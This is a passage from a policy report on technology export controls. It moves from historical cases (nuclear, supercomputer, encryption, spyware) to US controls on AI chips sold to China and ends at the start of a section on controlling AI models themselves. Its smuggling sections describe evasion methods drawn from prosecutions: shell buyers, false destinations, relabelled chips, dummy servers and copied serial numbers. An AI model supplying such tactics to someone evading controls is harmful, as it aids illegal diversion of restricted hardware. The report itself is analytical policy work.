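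Some governments disliked the method. Pakistan voted in favour, but its ambassador argued that a council of 15 states could not legislate for the world. The Council set up a committee to review how countries apply the resolution, but gave it no power to punish them. The committee collects national reports and matches governments that need help with those that offer it.

Countries have applied export controls unevenly. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, lists "weak and inconsistent implementation" among the main problems of the wider system of nuclear export controls, citing Malaysia and South Africa. A government with no nuclear industry may have more urgent work for its few trained officials than enforcing these controls, and smugglers can choose to move goods through its territory for that reason. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening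 UNSCR 1540* predicts that the risks will grow as more countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia plan nuclear power, unless their controls keep up.

It is hard to tell whether the resolution has kept a weapon from anyone, because few groups have seriously tried to get one. But it gives every government a legal duty aimed specifically at non-state actors, which most export controls do not. No comparable resolution covers AI.

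### Computers that outgrew the limits

Nuclear weapons designers and codebreakers need a lot of computing power, so the United States restricted exports of fast computers. American and Japanese companies made nearly all of the most powerful machines, and at first only those two governments had to agree on limits, which they set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the early 1990s a machine counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 the two governments raised the threshold to 1,500.

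In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new system for computer exports that sorted countries into four groups. Close allies could buy almost any computer, while a few states, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none. For the group in between, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, sellers needed an individual licence to export computers faster than the limits below.

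| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months, but ordinary products were still catching up with it. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling this group anything above 2,000 MTOPS, and by 1999 a desktop computer could exceed that figure. Apple used the rule to advertise its Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer that the US government classed as a weapon.

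Buyers could also link many ordinary machines into a cluster faster than any single computer they were allowed to import. Some got restricted machines directly. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary in Russia pleaded guilty to supplying computers to Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Manufacturers lobbied for higher limits to increase sales, so the increases only partly reflect what officials could no longer control. But a limit that the government has to raise every year or two cannot keep a fixed amount of computing power from anyone for long. At best, it keeps buyers some distance behind the newest machines. Helen Toner draws the same distinction for AI between limiting who reaches the frontier and denying a particular ability. Current US rules on AI chips also rely on performance thresholds.

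### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed most strong encryption software as a munition. From 1992, companies could export mass-market programs fairly easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, so American companies often sold a strong version of a program at home and a weak one abroad. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. Nobody had nearly enough computing power to try every 128-bit key, but in August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

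#### The program that became a book

In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Others put it on the internet, and users abroad soon had copies. In 1993 US authorities opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for suspected export violations. By the time they dropped it in January 1996 without charging him, people around the world were using PGP.

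MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules covered the program as software but not as printed text, so anyone could mail the book overseas, scan the pages and rebuild the program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997, scanning more than 6,000 pages. The State Department had already faced the same problem with the engineer Phil Karn, when it allowed him to export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing code from the book.

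#### Bernstein's case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges decided in his favour. They reasoned that source code counts as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials too much freedom to prevent people from publishing.

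The decision never became settled law. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

#### The controls end

The US government relaxed its controls on encryption in stages. President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's control list at the end of 1996, after which companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Officials dropped that condition in 1998. A new policy, announced in September 1999 and in force from January 2000, let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single review. It also let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

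Foreign competition had made the old controls on encryption exports expensive for American companies. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

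The controls had very little effect on anyone who went looking for PGP. They did delay strong encryption in the browsers and office software that most people used, which left law-abiding foreigners less secure for several years. Many websites still supported the weakened export-grade encryption of the 1990s long after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make these sites fall back on it and then break it.

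### Intrusion software and the spyware trade

In 1996 a larger group of states, including Russia, replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each decides whether to allow a sale. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, members extended the lists to cover the systems used to create, deliver and direct "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. Intrusion software is designed to evade a device's defences and then take data from it or change how its programs run.

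Security researchers objected that the wording also described their work. They often test a defence by writing a program that breaks it, and they send details of newly found flaws to colleagues and software makers in other countries. BIS published a draft of the American rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Companies feared they would need licences to discuss a flaw with their foreign employees. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking competition in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty.

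BIS did not adopt the draft, and the United States asked for changes. In December 2017, Wassenaar members exempted technology shared to report flaws or respond to cyber attacks. BIS's own version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Spyware companies adapted by setting up subsidiaries in other countries to escape any single country's export rules. The Mythical Beasts project at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and calls this practice "jurisdiction hopping". The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) lists it among the project's main findings. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers once export controls limited its sales. Investors also move money across borders in ways that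 make the real owners hard to identify, and founders and staff often reappear in new companies after the old ones attract scrutiny.

The controls have had some effect. FinFisher, a spyware maker in Munich, became insolvent in 2022 during a criminal investigation, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with supplying Turkey without a licence. That case depended on a government willing to act against a company in its jurisdiction. The Atlantic Council article recommends regulating the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and tracking important individuals as well as company names.

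Spyware is also harder to copy and keep using than PGP was. Apple, Google and other companies keep repairing the flaws it exploits, so a customer depends on the vendor for a steady supply of new flaws to exploit. A government that controls the vendor can therefore cut off the vendor's customers, as long as the vendor does not leave the country.

### Why some controls lasted

| Case | What governments controlled | Whose agreement they needed | Could a buyer copy it? | Evidence of delay |
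|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Arms, nuclear items and advanced industrial goods | Up to 17 allies | Usually only with great effort | A Soviet lag of 5 to 10 years, partly from other causes |
| Nuclear and missile groups | Equipment, materials and technology | Seven states at first, dozens later | Designs easily, equipment less so | Slower programmes since 1970, for disputed reasons |
| Fast computers | Machines above a set speed | Mainly the United States and Japan | Rarely, but ordinary machines caught up | Little, and a few years at most for any given speed |
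| Encryption | Programs and source code | Every country with good programmers | Yes, at almost no cost | Almost none for PGP, several years for everyday products |
| Intrusion software | Tools for making and directing spyware | About 40 members, and outsiders such as Israel | The code yes, the supply of new flaws no | Little beyond a few companies |

Controls lasted longest on equipment that was hard to make and came from a few countries whose governments agreed with one another. Even small groups found it difficult to agree, as France showed in the 1970s. Limits on computers did not last even though there were few suppliers, because manufacturers kept improving their machines until the performance of earlier supercomputers was ordinary. A control on a physical item can therefore be effective for five years and useless after ten.

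Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, American officials must consider whether foreign countries are developing an emerging technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad before they restrict it (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The encryption rules of the 1990s would have done badly on all three. Cremean thinks that most controls on AI software would be ineffective and that controls on hardware have limited benefits.

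Nearly all the evidence that export controls delayed access to technology concerns states. CoCom targeted the Soviet Union, and the nuclear and missile groups worried mainly about governments. PGP is the only one of these cases in which the main users were private individuals, and they got it almost immediately.

### Is encryption the right precedent for AI?

People who doubt that governments can contain AI often point to encryption, and Kapoor and Narayanan include it among their historical examples. The comparison works well for copying, because model weights are a file, as PGP was, and a government that tries to stop the file after publication will have the same trouble. It works less well for using the file, because one ordinary home computer was enough to get PGP's full benefit in 1991, while a leading AI model needs scarce hardware.

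Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, needs far more hardware to run than PGP did. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A company or a well-funded gang could rent that much, but few people have it at home. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run leading models. No country ever had comparable control over the computers that could run PGP.

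Other parts of AI look more like encryption. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chips and data centres are the only ingredient of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that much of this research needs little of either. He cites an analysis of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Governments would find it very hard to confine methods that so many small teams can discover and publish.

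The better precedent therefore depends on the model's size and whether a company hosts it. A small open-weight model that runs on a laptop will spread much as PGP did. A very large one is closer to the supercomputers of the 1990s, which governments could keep from some buyers until ordinary machines caught up. Hardware will likewise become less of a barrier as chips improve and developers fit more ability into smaller models. Hosted models are more like spyware, because the customer depends on a company that can end the service, and a government can restrict access only if it has power over that company.

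The legal precedent also may not protect model weights. The judges in Bernstein protected source code because people read and write it to communicate. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a court could accept that reasoning and still let the government restrict the weights.

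## Have export controls kept AI chips where governments want them?

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because nobody can copy them and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI data centres, has TSMC make and package most of them in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*).

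Even so, smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of US-restricted chips to China, and Chinese companies have rented others in third countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. China still has far less computing power than the United States, and its companies complain of shortages.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips with certain technical characteristics. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which it had designed to stay within the limits. The department extended the controls to those chips in October 2023. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said both rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture its own.

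Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025. Together, those chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The US government lifted the restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

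In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights, with countries sorted into tiers. Chip companies and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

In a second rule from the same week, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS told chip manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order restricted chips from a foreign factory through a front company. The November 2026 rule kept the presumption and left factories fewer ways to overcome it.

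In December 2025 President Trump cleared the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, for sale to China on condition that the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The move to case-by-case review followed in January. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad, which the licence requirement already covered because of their parent companies.

### Licences approved and chips delivered

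On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS granted the approvals, for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, between December 2025 and May 2026.

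Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has placed all four on a list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips.

Very few of the chips approved for China seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Outlook India cites a Reuters report that about ten Chinese companies had clearance by May but had received no chips. In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". Nvidia has since said that it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

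The licence conditions slowed deliveries while the Chinese government discouraged purchases. The 879,000 figure is therefore good evidence of what US officials were willing to allow, but weak evidence of how much computing power China gained. If all the chips had arrived, they would have exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

### Shell buyers and third countries

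Smugglers have to persuade a seller that a restricted chip is going somewhere permitted. Alan Hao Hsu did this with Hao Global, a Texas company he had founded in 2014 and left inactive for a decade. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, he began ordering H100s and H200s from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024, using a vacant office suite as the company's premises. He inspected the first order on 12 November. On 25 November the chips left for Singapore, and then went to Hong Kong, with papers for the Singapore shipment describing them as "Computer Servers".

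Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and that more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. But prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million worth of chips reached China. Commerce Department agents stopped one shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, about three months after the first chips left.

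The same investigation led to charges against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Prosecutors allege that his associates bought chips through straw purchasers, who posed as the real customers. Workers then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day.

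Malaysia and Singapore were convenient to name as false destinations because sellers did not need a licence to ship the chips there until November 2026. An indictment summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) accuses Greg Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles, of using both countries this way. One purchase order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but one of Lui's alleged partners soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Lui has not been convicted.

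The largest known case concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion from a US manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with sending the servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, later pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remained unproven, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

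Some buyers in China make little effort to hide their purchases of restricted chips. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often a small part of large orders covering many products and suppliers, so American officials would have had trouble spotting them.

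In its fuller report, C4ADS (2026) also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that one Hong Kong company handled $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its rules.

These records help show how chips travel, but not how many do. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. It also reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with unclear ownership, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware treats that whole sum as chips that reached China, which C4ADS does not claim.

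### How many chips did smugglers take to China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000, about a third of the AI computing power in China. The estimates combine two models, one of chips leaving legal supply chains and another of chips on sale in China.

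The first model starts with a database of smuggling allegations from indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that journalists and prosecutors found about a quarter of all smuggling, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 per cent as the upper limit). Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI used tax evasion and corporate fraud as partial guides.

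The second model multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They raised the result somewhat because some buyers probably arrange their own imports. Selling these chips inside China is legal, so dealers advertise openly and reporters can interview them.

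| Estimate, to the end of 2025 | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from alleged diversions | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from the grey market | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Aqib Zakaria, for the newsletter ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The combined range looks more precise than the evidence warrants. The researchers averaged random draws from the two models, which they acknowledge narrows the range, so its lower end is higher than either model's alone. The database also depends heavily on the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations, which account for about 250,000 of its 282,000 itemised H100-equivalents.

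The Megaspeed figure is especially uncertain. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has shown that they did, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

The agreement with Zakaria's figure is weak confirmation, since both estimates draw on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In that earlier study, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China during 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 20,000 to 800,000.

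Customs statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they record goods in transit, and not every server contains restricted chips.

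Tighter rules seem to have moved some demand from legal chips to smuggled ones. In testimony to Congress in 2025, Gregory C. Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024, soon after the United States closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800.

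### Renting a chip instead of importing it

A company that only wants computing power can use chips in another country. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in an AFP report carried by Head Topics as *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, said that Nvidia chips could be kept in the Malaysian state of Johor, in full compliance with US rules, while a customer in Shenzhen used them remotely.

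IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* describes shipping records showing that Aivres, a Chinese-owned company in California, sent at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from selling to China. The reported recipients included Megaspeed and a Malaysian provider, Aolani, both of which rent computing power to Alibaba and ByteDance. The records do not show that anyone broke the law.

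Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, so it understates how much restricted hardware Chinese companies could use. Some of the clearest evidence that they have used such hardware comes from their models. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* describes research by Unemployment Labs, a group led by a former OpenAI researcher. Developers begin training by filling a model with starting numbers, and the type of chip that generates those numbers affects their pattern. Traces of the pattern remain in the finished weights, which several Chinese companies publish, so the researchers could look for them.

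They first tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. They then found signs of Blackwell chips in six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. They estimated that five training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips (range 7,000 to 22,000). But the traces identify only the chips that produced the starting numbers, and a developer could have used others for the rest of the training. The method also cannot distinguish a smuggled chip in China from a rented one in Malaysia.

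### The November 2026 rule

BIS addressed this kind of rental in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 places under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

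BIS sets the limit at 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. Epoch AI's conversions imply that a B200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so about 300 B200s would reach the limit.

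Lawyers at WilmerHale call the threshold "notably low". The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed low-volume orders of more than twice as much computing power without a licence. The five Chinese training runs that Unemployment Labs studied used an average of about 2,400 Blackwell chips each, roughly eight times the new limit if those chips were comparable to B200s.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading its chips among connected sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that work as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers. That would work better for running many small, separate jobs than for training a very large model.

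The rule also covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters must obtain information about how the centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to companies from restricted countries had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which only rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

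The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among approved companies.

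BIS may not have the legal authority for all of the rule. WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access to chips. Congress did not pass the bill, but BIS issued the rule anyway. A company that challenges the rule could argue that BIS itself had thought it needed a new law.

BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal, because a licence had always been necessary if a company from a restricted country had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deals "significant but contestable". In its earlier advice on cloud computing, the agency had suggested otherwise.

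### What have the controls cost China?

Supporters of the controls point to the hardware gap between the United States and China. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages of computing power.

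Epoch AI's figures suggest a similar gap. If the smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, then China had roughly 9 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Without them it would have had about 6 per cent. Smuggling therefore added considerably to China's computing power but still left it far behind.

Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls, so the gap alone does not show what the controls achieved. The licence applications are better evidence of unmet demand. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips in about six months, well above the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply China had in total. Some applicants probably asked for more than they expected to sell, but the controls very likely kept a large number of chips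 out of China.

Smuggled chips can also sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. If training costs fall tenfold a year, paying double delays a buyer by only a few months, provided the buyer can find enough chips. A company that needs tens of thousands may not find that many at any price.

Wirescreen, a business-intelligence firm, found in Chinese military procurement records that the controls caused "friction and shortages" and that military buyers relied increasingly on intermediaries and shell companies. But restricted Nvidia chips kept appearing in the records after each new round of controls. Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that many of these records show attempts to buy chips and do not prove that the buyers received them.

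Critics say the controls have helped Huawei. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the restrictions encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own competitive chips. Huawei said in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Poe Zhao, who writes about Chinese technology, told AFP that Nvidia's chips still make work on advanced AI faster and easier but are no longer the only option. Training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering.

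It is hard to say how much of this progress the controls caused. They gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia, and gave the Chinese government a strong reason to support Huawei. But the government has also restricted American chips that the United States was willing to sell, including the H20. So lifting the US controls might not win those customers back, and it would give Chinese developers better hardware in the meantime.

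Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls have probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers since 2023, while increasing the chance that China will later have a chip industry the United States cannot restrict. That may be a good trade-off for the United States if the next few years of AI development matter most. It looks much worse if Chinese companies begin to export large numbers of advanced chips, because buyers elsewhere would then have a supplier outside American control.

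### Who checks where the chips are?

BIS relies on sellers to investigate their customers. A seller has the best information about an order, but it also earns money if the sale goes ahead. Fortune (2026) describes corporate compliance programmes as the intended "cure-all" for the controls, and concludes that officials have caught some diversion but have not stopped it.

Physical inspections can also miss smuggled equipment. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say Sun helped set up "dummy" servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect equipment that had already gone to China. Allen testified that smugglers also labeled other machines with the serial numbers of servers they had sent away, which an inspector who only counts the machines and reads the labels will miss.

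Nvidia's own inspections don't fully prevent smuggling either. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

C4ADS recommends giving BIS more staff and money to check chips after delivery. The November rule increases the need for these checks because BIS must now review exports to five more large markets and track changes in who uses a data centre. Other governments can help. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

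#### Location verification

Some members of Congress want to help with these checks by requiring restricted chips to have a way of verifying their location. Fudan University describes their proposal, the Chip Security Act, as a pair of similar bills introduced in the Senate and House in May 2025. The proposal imposes no duty on chipmakers unless Congress enacts it, though BIS could make verification a condition of particular licences.

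One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a secret key that identifies it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time t between message and reply sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × t) / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so in practice the limit would be closer to 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was still in the region and had not moved to Beijing, but it could not determine the chip's exact location. Network delays would make the result less precise.

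Relabelling a box or copying a serial number would not defeat this test, as long as nobody could extract the chip's secret key. An owner could disconnect a chip from the internet, but a chip that stopped responding would at least give inspectors a reason to visit. Location checks might therefore have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme much earlier.

Location verification does nothing about rental, since a chip in Johor will report its location as Johor whoever is using it. Chips already sold would need a software update, if they could support the feature at all. Buyers may also dislike a foreign government being able to locate their hardware. According to Fudan University's analysis, research institutions in Europe and Asia could come under this kind of monitoring if it became a condition for receiving chips without a licence.

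### A few chips or one rented server

The limit in the November rule is far above what a small group needs. A server with eight H100s has a combined TPP of about 126,000, or 1 per cent of the limit, so the data-centre test would not apply to a customer who rented one, even a customer based in China.

The destination rule does cover small orders, because it sets no minimum amount of computing power. A gang in Thailand that wanted a single new server would now need a supplier with a licence. It could still rent a server, or have someone buy one in a country where no licence is required. The rule also covers transfers within Thailand, but officials would be unlikely to notice the sale of one second-hand server.

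Chinese procurement records show that small purchases get through easily. The buyers C4ADS identified were institutions in China, the country the controls target most directly, and many had government or military ties. They still obtained 56 chips in about six months, enough for seven eight-chip servers. Epoch AI's list of alleged smugglers includes a college student with six chips. A non-state group would have less money and fewer connections than a Chinese university, but it would face fewer restrictions in most of the world.

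A small number of chips is enough for some harmful purposes. According to Thubron, many of the Chinese military records concern a single eight-chip server or rented computing time, and analysts think such access can help researchers adapt open-weight models for cyber operations or weapons work. One military cybersecurity unit wanted servers to run Hashcat, a password-cracking program that doesn't need an AI model. Nvidia says a few dozen second-hand chips could not power advanced military AI systems. That is probably true of training a leading model, but a group that downloads a finished model doesn't need to train one.

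Export controls matter more to a group that wants to run many copies of a model at once. Ordering hundreds of chips would cost more and be more likely to attract a supplier's attention. A company that rents out chips would also see the unusual demand, but it would have to check what the customer was doing as well as where the customer was based.

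## Can a government keep an AI model from foreign users?

The US government has tried twice to control AI models directly. In January 2025 it restricted the weights of the most advanced models, and in June 2026 it restricted the use of two models that customers could reach only over the internet. It never enforced the first control, and it lifted the second after 18 days.

### The control on model weights

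The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the US control list, covering the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes it as a worldwide licence requirement, but it had large exceptions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt. The rule also applied to some weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with US technology.

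A fixed threshold of this kind covers fewer of the models with a given ability as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for that ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 with about 10^24 two years later. That is a hundredth of the computing power that triggered the control.

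Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to JD Supra (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". BIS promised a replacement, but the one it issued in November 2026 mainly restricts chips. Holland & Knight notes that the new rule deleted entry 4E091 and the claim over foreign-trained weights.

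The entry was therefore still formally on the control list in June 2026, when the government decided to act against two of Anthropic's models. But a control on weights would have been little use, because most of Anthropic's customers use the models without ever receiving the weights.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in software. An attacker could use the same ability to find flaws and break into systems.

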